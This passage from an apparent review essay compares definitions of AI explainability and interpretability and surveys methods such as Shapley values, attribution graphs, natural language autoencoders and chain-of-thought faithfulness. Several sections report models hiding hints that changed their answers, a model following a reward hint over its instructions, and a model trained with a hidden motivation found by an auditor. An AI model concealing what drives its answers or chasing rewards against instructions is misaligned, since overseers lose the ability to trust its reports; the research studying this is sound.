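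A general description of the data would probably not have mentioned this faulty batch, though. The researchers suspected the batch because the model's internal activity showed signs of Russian well before the answer began. The data became part of an explanation once they had connected it to the model's behaviour, whereas a description of training data without that connection is useful background but not an explainability approach.

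### A language model's own account of its answer

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Users can also ask a model to explain an answer afterwards. Both kinds of text are easy to deliver to users because they are in plain language, but it is less clear that they contain information about how the model reached its answer.

Researchers often test this by planting a hint and checking whether the model's text mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, another language model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. It did in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases, with a range from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The kind of hint mattered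 a lot:

| What the hint told the model | Share of chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had found this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

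These percentages also depend on the method. A second way of classifying the same cases gave an overall figure of 82.6%. For one model, DeepSeek-R1, Young got 74.8%, compared with 39% in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues. Young thinks more explicit hints are part of the reason.

Users may see less than the researchers did. A rougher keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A company that showed users only the final answers would leave out most of this information.

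Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that nobody should treat a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further checks. They set four conditions for a faithful one:

- **Causal relevance:** the written steps make a difference to the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer really rests on those steps and not on something else.
- **Completeness:** the text includes every critical cause of the answer.
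- **Soundness:** the reasoning follows the appropriate standards, such as those of logic.

Barez and colleagues give the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. Its written steps give the third side as 16 cm but later use the correct length, 13 cm, with no correction in between. The final answer of 30 cm is right, but a third side of 16 cm would have given 33 cm. Barez and colleagues think such gaps between the written steps and the model's computation are likely to persist, because a network computes many things in parallel while a chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences.

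A language model classified 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought. It labeled 21.7% as relying on the chain as an account of a model's internal computation, either in their methods or in an argument that a system was safe. Among medical papers, the share was 14 out of 35.

The title overstates the argument, since Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can be a useful explanation, or part of one, once someone has validated it. Their fourth condition, soundness, is also awkward. They say it isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary. If a model refuses a loan for a bad reason, a faithful explanation has to give that reason.

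In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to an earlier version of the paper, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a chain which leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the chains did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. But replacing these chains with three dots often changed the answer again, in up to 60% of cases in one setting. So those chains had helped to produce the answers even though they left out the hint.

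They also sampled many chains for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in attached data or in black squares marking an answer. These results are good evidence that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of a chain irrelevant, but they don't help users much, because users normally read only one chain.

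Training can make models' explanations of their own answers more faithful. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word or a user's opinion into questions. They rewarded two models for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer and for leaving it out if it hadn't. For example, a model asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful, but switch to "to take credit" when the word "secretly" is inserted. It would then be rewarded for mentioning that word. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a set of questions absent from training. The improvement carried over weakly at best from one kind of insertion to the other. Models that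 had only learned to predict which insertions would change their answers still struggled to mention them when explaining those answers.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) went beyond hints and tested whether a model's explanation helps a second model predict how the first would answer a related question. The explanations helped with these predictions for every model tested.

Showing a model's account to users should therefore count as an explainability approach, though often a poor one. The text tends to vary with what the model does, unlike the letter from the clerk who never looked at the points table. Barez and colleagues' conditions are good standards for judging the result. The case against counting it is stronger when some influence never appears in the text. Showing users the final answers of GPT-OSS-120B was not a way to explain the effect of Young's hints, though those answers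 may explain other things.

Explanations that users request after an answer deserve more suspicion than reasoning that comes before it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that if a system doesn't use chains of thought to reason, any chain it generates plays no role in the system. Asking for an explanation may also change how a model makes its decision, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026).

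### Tracing computations inside a network

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a neural network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. It classifies mechanistic interpretability as a post-hoc, model-specific kind of explainable AI. The basic unit of mechanistic interpretability is the feature, a pattern of internal activity that researchers can connect to a concept such as Texas. An attribution graph is a diagram showing which features contributed to which others and to the output.

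Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues used such a graph on Claude Haiku 3.5:

1. The researchers used a stand-in for the model, which imitated it but had components they could inspect.
2. They asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas.
3. They drew the attribution graph, in which a Texas feature became active before the model produced the answer "Austin".
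4. They suppressed the Texas feature and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The graph was only a guess about the original model, because it came from the stand-in and could have misrepresented the original. The last step turned that guess into a finding by changing the original model's answer. Šekrst and Geld add that this step reduces the risk of misrepresentation but doesn't remove it, because the features still belong to the stand-in.

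The researchers clearly extracted information, but they seem to have delivered it only to themselves and to readers of their paper. A researcher can be the person an explanation is for, since Langer and colleagues expect developers to be among the people who want explanations. A researcher who labels features, draws a graph and reads it has both obtained the information and put it into a usable form.

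An analyst's understanding of the result completes an approach only if the analysis was meant to inform the analyst. A developer who analyses the refusal to find a fault in the model doesn't need to deliver the result to anyone else, but an analysis meant for the applicant is unfinished until it is delivered to them.

A graph that helps a researcher may be useless to others. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the results of such tools as complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret carefully. Most users of Claude would need someone to interpret the Dallas graph for them before it could explain anything.

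Some work in mechanistic interpretability falls outside the definition because it aims only to control a model, as when a researcher changes a feature just to get a different output. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists more reliable control over models as one of the field's benefits, alongside understanding.

### Machines that put internal activity into words

Some newer methods do the translating automatically. They start from an activation, a list of numbers that records a network's internal state at one point. A natural language autoencoder, the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, uses two more copies of the model. One turns the activation into a short text, and the other reads only that text and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which the researchers measure as

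1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not require text that a person can read. The researchers kept the text readable by first training the copies on ordinary written summaries and then penalising large departures from that style. So people designed the delivery, even though a machine writes the text.

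In one test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. An autoencoder that describes the model's activations in text suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and used that answer, and an attribution graph supported this account. But the autoencoder's texts also contain false details. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt, and the rate of false claims about prompts stayed roughly flat during training. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also warns that such explanations can be incomplete or inaccurate.

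Šekrst and Geld have a more basic objection, that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it describes what the activation does. Suppose a text contains two claims, that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If someone replaced the second with a false claim, for instance that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction score might hardly change.

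Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the content of the texts matters. They told Opus 4.6 to give an odd number but hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then edited the autoencoder's text so that even numbers brought a penalty, reconstructed the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's internal activity. The model then gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld reply that this connects the activation to the choice but doesn't show that the activation is a belief about rewards, since a representation of the instructions could have the same effect. That seems right, so each claim about an activation's role needs its own test.

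Even so, using an autoencoder to study a model counts as an explainability approach. The text it produces contains information from inside the model, and a researcher can read it. An explainer can be a program, so it doesn't matter that a machine both extracts the information and puts it into words. However, Šekrst and Geld's objection limits what the approach can explain. For example, a text may be good evidence that the model is representing Texas but poor evidence of what that representation does.

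### Explanations that only programs read

Some explanations are used only by machines. While an autoencoder is training, its second copy processes many explanations that no person sees. A lender could similarly have a program calculate Shapley values for every refusal and block any refusal to which the applicant's postcode contributed. Palacio and colleagues say that such explanations no longer serve to explain and are part of a verification system.

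It is unclear whether the definition applies when a program, rather than a person, receives the explanation. One reason to say it doesn't is that understanding can be thought of as unique to humans, but that is open to question. If understanding is a set of abilities, as Speith and colleagues propose, some programs seem to gain it from explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model got better at predicting another model's answers after reading explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports prediction experiments with both people and language models. Anthropic gave an automated auditor a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. With an autoencoder, the auditor identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time without access to the data used to implant it, compared with less than 3% when it had only other tools.

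Palacio and colleagues' conclusion still holds for the lender's blocking program, for a different reason. Langer and colleagues' definition requires information to reach stakeholders, and the program has no stake in whether the lender treats applicants fairly, however well it predicts the model's scores. The program is a check on the model if it only blocks refusals, but if it also reports the reasons to a loan officer, it is an intermediary in an explainability approach, like the developer who studies a model and explains it to a regulator. Anthropic's auditor is also an intermediary when it passes its findings to researchers.

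### Where the definition needs a ruling

Two requirements account for most exclusions. The information must come from the system, which rules out descriptions of training data, and it must be for someone with a stake in the system, which rules out programs that check explanations automatically. The requirement about how the information is delivered excludes less than one might expect, because a form that is useless to an applicant may suit an expert.

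The definition doesn't specify what the "system" includes. A developer could argue that it includes the training data, in which case any description of the data would qualify. It is better to limit the system to the trained model and the software that runs with it. Otherwise, a company could claim an explainability approach without examining its model.

The definition also doesn't specify how closely the information must depend on the system's workings. This matters most for language models, whose accounts of their own outputs can reflect some influences and omit others. A reasonable minimum is that the account would tend to change if what it is supposed to explain changed. Researchers can test this by planting hints in prompts, but a company would have to run a separate test for each kind of influence it claims to explain.

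Finally, the definition refers to stakeholders but doesn't require anyone to say which ones. An attribution graph can be enough to complete an approach meant for researchers, but an approach meant for the public would need more than the same graph. Anyone who claims to have an explainability approach should therefore say whom it is for.

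## Ways of separating explainability from interpretability

Suppose the lender advertises its points table as "interpretable" and a rival advertises its neural network as "explainable". Whether a customer learns anything from the difference depends on whose definitions the two companies use. Researchers have drawn the line between the words in at least six places. Four items help to compare their proposals:

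- **A small decision tree:** a model that asks a few yes-or-no questions and then gives an output. The lender's table becomes one if the program asks first about income and then about debt.
- **A Shapley plot:** a bar chart of Shapley values, such as −35 for the refused applicant's low income and −15 for the debt.
- **A circuit:** a group of connected parts inside a neural network that together carry out a recognisable step, such as getting from Dallas to Texas.
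- **A refusal letter with reasons:** for example, the letter telling the applicant that a high income would have brought approval.

### What a model is and what it does

Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that researchers were holding the field back by using "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. They call interpretability a passive characteristic of a model, the degree to which it makes sense to a human observer. Explainability is an active characteristic, which covers "any action or procedure taken by a model" to clarify its inner workings. Under these definitions, a points table for scoring applicants would be interpretable because people could understand it by reading it, while a program that answered applicants' questions about their scores would be explainable.

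The definition of explainability as an active property adapts a dictionary entry, which defines an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make something clear. The adapted version adds an audience and replaces "someone" with the model.

That replacement is a problem because most models take no such action. When an analyst runs LIME on the lender's model, the model only returns scores. Under a literal reading of the definition, hardly any system would be explainable except those that comment on their own outputs. Arrieta and colleagues can't intend this, since they also count techniques that analysts apply to a finished model as part of explainability. They also call interpretability passive, but shortly afterward define it as the ability "to explain or to provide the meaning in understandable terms", which sounds active.

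In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) corrected the distinction by specifying who interprets and who explains. A person or another program interprets a system by assigning meaning to it, so the interpreter is active while the system is passive. Explaining the system means producing details or reasons that the interpreter can work with more easily. A separate component can produce them, so this definition includes LIME.

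Čyras and colleagues also think that a system can be interpretable but hard to explain. One of their examples, a program that reroutes traffic in a telecommunications network, suggests how. An engineer might be able to read every constraint on the route, such as a maximum number of hops, and still not see why no route satisfies them all. An explanation would identify the conflicting constraints and one that could be relaxed.

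### Readable models and explained black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes building an interpretable model from explaining a black box. Designers of an interpretable model constrain its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. For example, they might require that a debt never raise an applicant's score. Rudin thinks the right constraints vary by field, so she offers no general definition of interpretability. Explainable machine learning starts with a black box, a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. It then adds a second model, a surrogate, which people call the explanation.

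Rudin separates explainability from interpretability because she wants people to stop using explained black boxes for high-stakes decisions, such as those about parole or medical treatment. Her first argument is that an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the black box would equal it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a person reading it can't tell whether it is right in a given case. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, adds that when an explanation looks wrong, the fault may lie in the black box or in the model used to explain it.

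An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly without reflecting how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and that it may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, without using race itself.

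Some of her arguments concern how people use such programs. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge has to add that consideration by hand, and some judges may not know this. It also needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks get each one wrong 1% of the time, more than half of all forms will contain an error. (The figure is about 73% if the errors are independent.)

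Rudin denies that people have to accept these problems in return for accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more. Her best-known comparison is between COMPAS and a model that fits in one sentence. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two were about equally accurate on records from Broward County in Florida.

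An algorithm called CORELS found those rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the penalty for each added rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best set of rules is computationally hard, and Rudin admits that interpretable models can take much more effort to build. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when a flawed model could keep someone in prison. She suggests a law that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well interpretable models perform.

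### Replies to Rudin

The claim that explanations must be wrong holds for a second model that stands in for the whole black box, but some explanations are much narrower. "With a high income, you would have scored 70" is exactly true of the lender's model, although nobody could rebuild the model from it. Rudin treats such counterfactuals separately. She objects that knowing the smallest change that would reverse a decision doesn't help a judge weigh facts the model never received.

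Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning but deny that this makes them useless. They point out that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on those experts anyway. They cite a 2024 study by Senoner and others in which radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also had saliency maps. They also cite a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's outputs would change with its inputs.

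This refutes the view that approximate explanations never help. It is weaker support for relying on them, since Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations made human-AI teams perform worse overall, and Haag's synthesis found only a small average benefit. It also doesn't rebut Rudin's main recommendation, because a hospital gains little by choosing an opaque model and explaining it if a readable one does the job equally well. Her stricter law would still allow black boxes where no readable model performs as well, as with large language models.

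Another objection is that readability doesn't depend only on a model's form. The blog post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* asks readers to replace the labels in a simple causal model with random strings. The model's content stays the same, but it looks much harder to interpret. The lender's table would also be harder to interpret if its rows and columns were labeled "Q7" and "V2" instead of "income" and "debt". Rudin can reply that she asks for meaningful features as well as a simple form, but then interpretability depends partly on what people know about the labels.

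A real system can also combine interpretability with explainability. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) distinguishes the terms much as Rudin does, using "interpretability" for understanding a model's internal mechanics and "explainability" for giving reasons after the fact. Its system ends in a decision tree, which is interpretable, but earlier modules supply the tree's inputs along with justifications for them. Someone could follow every branch of the tree without knowing whether to trust its inputs.

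Rudin would rather not call approximations "explanations", and suggests "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead. She says interpretable models "provide their own explanations". On her account, interpretable models come with real explanations and the models labelled "explainable" don't, though a customer might not guess this from the names.

### Interpretation as work on an explanation

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that people can already explain a neural network's outputs in the same sense that scientists explain anything else. But they say people often lack an explanation they can understand, and interpretation means producing one.

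Erasmus and colleagues support this with four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science. Each account connects the thing being explained (the explanandum) to what explains it (the explanans). They apply all four to an 18-layer network that classifies mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer.

| Account | What an explanation has to do | How it applies to the mammogram network |
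|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Deduce the event from facts and at least one law | Deduce an image's class from its input numbers, all the weights, and the rule that the most probable class wins |
| Inductive-statistical | Show that facts and a statistical law made the event likely | Use the training procedure and data to show that the classifications are likely to be accurate |
| Causal-mechanical | Show which causal processes and interactions led to the event | Follow the image through the layers and the signals that pass between nodes |
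| New mechanist | Identify the parts and activities that regularly produce the event | Describe the nodes, layers and signals from the input to the final class |

None of these accounts limits how long an explanation may be. Suppose the result x follows from a law L and some facts E. If someone replaces L with many smaller laws that together entail it, x still follows. In symbols, with ⊨ again standing for "entails":

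if L + E ⊨ x and L₁ + … + Lₙ ⊨ L, then L₁ + … + Lₙ + E ⊨ x

The deduction is harder to follow, but it is still a deduction. Erasmus and colleagues argue similarly for the other accounts and conclude that added complexity never makes anything less explainable. It can make things harder to understand, because understanding also depends on the person. They therefore think the supposed trade-off between a network's accuracy and its explainability is really one between accuracy and understanding.

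An interpretation replaces one explanation with another that is easier to understand. It can do this by covering fewer cases. Erasmus and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to return the absolute value of a number, so that h(x) = |x| explains all its outputs. Someone who cares only about positive inputs can use f(x) = x instead. An interpretation can also approximate the network with a simpler function whose outputs are close to the network's. LIME and Shapley values do both, so Erasmus and colleagues class them as tools of interpretation. Rudin's survey leaves out the same two tools because they explain black boxes and interpretable models don't need them.

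An interpretation may also change only the form of an explanation. For example, a person can understand a table without understanding an equivalent formula. A restatement could therefore be exactly faithful and still help, which matters for Rudin's argument about fidelity. She would presumably answer that people should then use the readable version from the start. A decision tree can imitate a network as closely as anyone likes, but this option is limited in practice because the trees that imitate useful networks tend to be very large.

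Some philosophers object that an explanation has to suit its audience, so a derivation nobody can follow doesn't explain anything. Erasmus and colleagues reply that understanding something requires having an explanation of it, but not the reverse, since people learning a subject can often give an explanation before they understand it. The point about learners is fair, but it doesn't defeat the objection. These philosophers make understanding part of the definition of an explanation, as Bohlender and Köhl do, rather than inferring their view from the claim that understanding requires an explanation.

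A drawback of the proposal is that "explainable" excludes nothing. A printout of all Kimi K3's parameters, with the arithmetic behind one answer, would count as an explanation of that answer. Erasmus and colleagues accept that their view lets in many bad explanations, but if every network is explainable, a customer would learn nothing from an advertisement that calls one explainable. It is also debatable whether a single network's weights amount to a law, which the deductive account requires, or are just more facts about that network.

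### Finding out, telling, and making sense

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024), a survey of research on language-processing systems, distinguishes methods from explanations. A method extracts insights into some mechanism of the system, and an explanation also communicates those insights to stakeholders in terms they can understand. For example, calculating Shapley values is a method, while plotting them and telling people how to read the plot makes an explanation.

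This distinction is close to the one between extraction and delivery in Langer and colleagues' definition, but the vocabulary differs. Calderon and Reichart use "interpretability method" and "explainability method" interchangeably for extraction, so their distinction does not separate interpretability from explainability.

Calderon and Reichart define methods this broadly because analysis alone may be enough for some people. For example, a regulator might only need to know that a model performs about equally well for two groups. But the regulator still has to receive that result in some form, so the example shows only that the communication can be simple. The survey is also inconsistent about the distinction. Its introduction defines interpretability as extracting insights and communicating them, in the same words it later uses to define an explanation.

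Zhong similarly separates making sense of evidence from giving an account to others. For Zhong, interpretability is the degree to which an observer can get a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make an event understandable. Interpretation happens both before and after an explanation is given. At the lender, the analyst interprets the scores and writes to the applicant, who then has to interpret the letter. Unlike Calderon and Reichart, Zhong doesn't treat a calculation as interpretation, because its results are only candidate evidence until a person makes sense of them.

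Zhong acknowledges that the two terms, defined this way, no longer sort AI systems into two groups. The lender would have to say in its advertisement who can interpret the table. Zhong also departs from the scheme by defining "post-hoc interpretability" as the capacity to derive information about a trained model with an additional method. An analyst could have that capacity even if no one understood the results.

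In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Saeed and Omlin (2021) quote three conflicting pairs of definitions from earlier surveys and then add their own. In their definitions, explainability provides insights to a particular audience to meet a need, such as justifying a decision or improving a model. Interpretability is the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience knows about the subject. A Shapley plot could therefore be highly interpretable to a lender's analyst but barely interpretable to a loan applicant.

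The definition is relevant to anyone writing a refusal letter, because the letter has to make sense to the applicant. Its weakness is that false information often makes sense too. If an applicant already believes that lenders turn people down for being in debt, a letter that wrongly gives debt as the reason would fit that belief better than the correct letter, and so would be more interpretable under this definition. Saeed and Omlin call their distinction "not ideal" and offer it as a first step, and a second step would have to add fidelity.

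### Structure and scientific content

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines both terms for scientists who want to learn about the world from a model. Interpretability concerns the model's structure, and whether people can understand or approximate how it gets from inputs to outputs. Explainability concerns its scientific content, and whether people can connect what they have learned from the model with what they know about the subject.

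Newton's law of gravity is both interpretable and explainable. It is interpretable without any data because its form is equally easy to read whatever the strength of gravity. It is explainable because physicists can relate its parts to other knowledge. The formulas astronomers use for the density of dark matter halos (the clumps of unseen matter around galaxies) are interpretable but not explainable. Astronomers know how each parameter changes the curve but can't say why the curve has that shape.

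For physicists, this distinction bears on whether they have discovered anything. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a program that searches gravitational data for a simple formula and returns

V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³

The first term is Newton's. A physicist of Newton's time could read the whole formula but couldn't determine from it alone whether the second term was a fault in how the program measures simplicity, a reason to trust the program less, or evidence that Newton's theory was incomplete.

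Under this distinction, whether something is explainable depends on the state of science. If someone derived the shape of dark matter halos tomorrow, the formulas would become explainable without changing. Gambhir and colleagues accept this, since they hold that explainability requires domain knowledge. But this makes the word awkward to use outside research. The lender's letter gives the applicant the exact reason the program refused the loan, yet the model wouldn't be explainable in this sense unless someone connected low income with what economists know about unpaid loans.

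Other authors associate domain knowledge with interpretability instead. In Rudin's account, the constraints that make a model interpretable can include causal and physical knowledge. The blog post about random labels defines interpretability as connecting a model's internal quantities to the outside world. Gambhir and colleagues' own distinction is not sharp. They call interpretability independent of domain knowledge, but they also say that giving parts of a model a meaning, such as "the strength of gravity", helps people interpret it.

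### Where each proposal puts the four items

The authors classify some of the four items themselves, and the remaining entries in the table follow from their definitions.

| Proposal | Small decision tree | Shapley plot | Circuit | Refusal letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrieta and colleagues | Interpretable | Explainability, though an analyst makes it | Explainability, though researchers find it | Explainability, if the system supplies the reasons |
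| Rudin | Interpretable | Explanation of a black box, better called a summary | Unclear, since it describes a black box without imitating it | The model's own explanation if the model is readable, otherwise an after-the-fact one |
| Erasmus and colleagues | Explainable, like every model | Interpretation | Explanation by mechanism, and an interpretation if it replaces one that is harder to follow | Interpretation |
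| Calderon and Reichart | Interpretability method | Explanation, if guidance comes with it | Result of an interpretability method | Explanation |
| Zhong | Interpretable to people who can read it | Explanation, once someone offers it to a reader | Evidence for an analyst to interpret | Explanation, which the applicant must interpret |
| Saeed and Omlin | Neither, until someone uses it to inform an audience | Explainability, and interpretable to analysts | Explainability, and interpretable to specialists | Explainability, and interpretable if it makes sense to the applicant |
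| Gambhir and colleagues | Interpretable, and possibly explainable | Interpretability, until someone compares it with domain knowledge | Interpretability | Explainability only if it draws on knowledge about lending |

The authors disagree most about the Shapley plot. It counts as explanation for Rudin and interpretation for Erasmus and colleagues, even though both describe it as an approximation of a model that is hard to understand. Calderon and Reichart would ask whether anyone had told the reader what the bars mean. The circuit is hard to classify using Rudin's distinction because researchers find it after training, as with other explanations of black boxes, but it is part of the network itself and not a second model. Under most of the proposals, the letter is an explanation of some kind, but Erasmus and colleagues would call it an interpretation of a fuller explanation that the lender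 already had.

### Which notion implies the other

The proposals also disagree about whether a model can have one property without the other.

| Proposal | Is every interpretable model explainable? | Is every explainable model interpretable? |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin | Yes, because it provides its own explanations | No, because people produce explanations for black boxes too |
| Čyras and colleagues | No, because some readable programs are hard to explain | In effect, because explaining a system makes it easier to interpret |
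| Erasmus and colleagues | Yes, because every model is explainable | Not necessarily, because someone has to find an easier explanation |
| Gambhir and colleagues | No, because a readable formula may have no known connection to physics | Yes, at least in part, because people must read something off a model before they can relate it to science |

Arrieta and colleagues agree with Rudin on the second question. They say people can explain a model that isn't interpretable, because interpretability comes from the model's design. Saeed and Omlin's definition applies to insights rather than models, and someone has to provide insights before anyone can judge whether they make sense.

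Zhong's review of the literature shows how easy it is to confuse claims about how interpretability and explainability are related. It describes one group of authors as treating interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability, on the grounds that transparent models can explain their outputs by default. But the prerequisite claim implies that every explainable model is interpretable, whereas the reason given for it implies that every interpretable model is explainable. Zhong then presents a second group, who hold that explainable models are interpretable by default, as reversing the first group's view, although this is the same as the prerequisite claim.

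Many of these conflicts are only about word use. Rudin could agree with Gambhir and colleagues on every fact about the halo formulas and still disagree about whether to call them explainable, because Rudin asks whether people can follow the calculation, while Gambhir and colleagues ask whether it fits with the rest of physics.

Rudin and Zhong would still disagree even if everyone used the same vocabulary. Rudin says that interpretable models provide their own explanations, while Zhong says that someone still has to communicate the relevant result. Rudin is right that an explanation read directly from the lender's table can't misrepresent the model in the way an imitation can. But Zhong is right that the lender still has to write the letter, because the refused applicant has never seen the table.

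## The case for one concept, and how researchers use the words

One way to avoid these conflicts is to treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as two names for the same thing. Miller (2017) does this in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of social science research on how people explain things to each other. He adopts an earlier definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and explicitly equates the two terms.

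### A single scale of understanding

Miller doesn't argue for this step at length, but the definition supports it, because it measures what an observer understands, and people can reach the same understanding in different ways. A lender can explain a decision, or it can use a system whose decisions are easier to understand without explanation. If a loan officer understands a refusal equally well whether it came from a points table or a neural network, the two systems are equally interpretable in Miller's sense, and so equally explainable.

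The officer could be relying on a false account of the network. In that case the officer doesn't understand the cause of the refusal, and the network would score low on Miller's scale. But the officer may not know the account is false, and could find out by reading the table but not by reading a surrogate. So how someone reaches an account matters as evidence that they understand, even though it isn't part of the definition.

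Miller distinguishes how understandable a decision is from the act of explaining it, which he calls "explanation". He also argues that showing someone the causes of a decision is not always enough to explain it. His example is a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. If someone asks why it labelled a picture a beetle and not a spider, the answer is that the animal has six legs and a spider has eight. A printout of every feature would contain that answer, but the person would have to find it.

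### One definition for both routes

Langer and colleagues' definition of an explainability approach covers both models designed to be readable and methods applied to a finished model. If "explainability" already includes both, a second term may add nothing.

Langer and colleagues don't make this argument. They list "explainability" and "interpretability" among their keywords, but in the main text they don't define "interpretability" or contrast it with "explainability". They say that people commonly see decision trees and rule-based models, which Rudin would call interpretable, as "inherently explainable". They use "interpretable" to describe information, for example when they warn that only developers and other experts can interpret much of what current approaches provide. Speith's later definition, in Speith and Steffen, is just as broad, because either route can provide information about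 a system. All of these authors work with one concept, but they don't argue against having two.

Leue and colleagues also apply "interpretability" to information. They build on the abilities-based account of understanding that Speith and others proposed, using "comprehensibility" for understanding how information is presented and "interpretability" for understanding its content. A Shapley plot would be comprehensible but not interpretable to an applicant who can see that one bar is longer than another but doesn't know what the bars measure.

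Langer and colleagues can use one term partly because they have other words for the differences a second term would mark. "Ante-hoc" and "post-hoc" roughly mark the difference that matters to Rudin, and the definition itself distinguishes extracting information from providing it. The definition doesn't address Gambhir and colleagues' question of whether a model's content fits with the rest of physics, so scientists who care about that would still need another term.

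### What the conflicting definitions prove

Another argument for a single concept is that researchers disagree about how to distinguish the two words. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) uses "explainable" only for black-box models that people might understand with post-hoc techniques. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023), an explainable model is always interpretable. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka and *Explain To Decide* (2023) both link one word to "why?" and the other to "how?", but they pair them in opposite ways.

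| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* | The model itself provides interpretations people can understand | The model is still a black box |
| *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* | People can understand how inputs lead to outputs | Something more, which always includes interpretability |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Understanding the internal workings: "how?" | Understanding the outputs: "why?" |
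| *Explain To Decide* | "Why?" | Understanding the internal procedures: "how?" |

A customer can't tell just from a lender calling its model "explainable" whether anyone can read the model. Even a familiar definition may not help. The software engineering review quotes Miller's definition of interpretability while distinguishing interpretability from explainability, although Miller had equated them.

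The 2020 survey expressed hope that the field would standardise its terms as it matured. Five years later, Mumuni and Mumuni, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, still reported no agreed definitions. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* makes the milder complaint that existing definitions are precise enough to label techniques but don't necessarily help people navigate the field.

Researchers' disagreement about what the two words mean is a good reason not to rely on either word alone, but it gives us little reason to think there is only one concept to name. Britons and Americans disagree about what "football" means, but soccer and American football are still different games.

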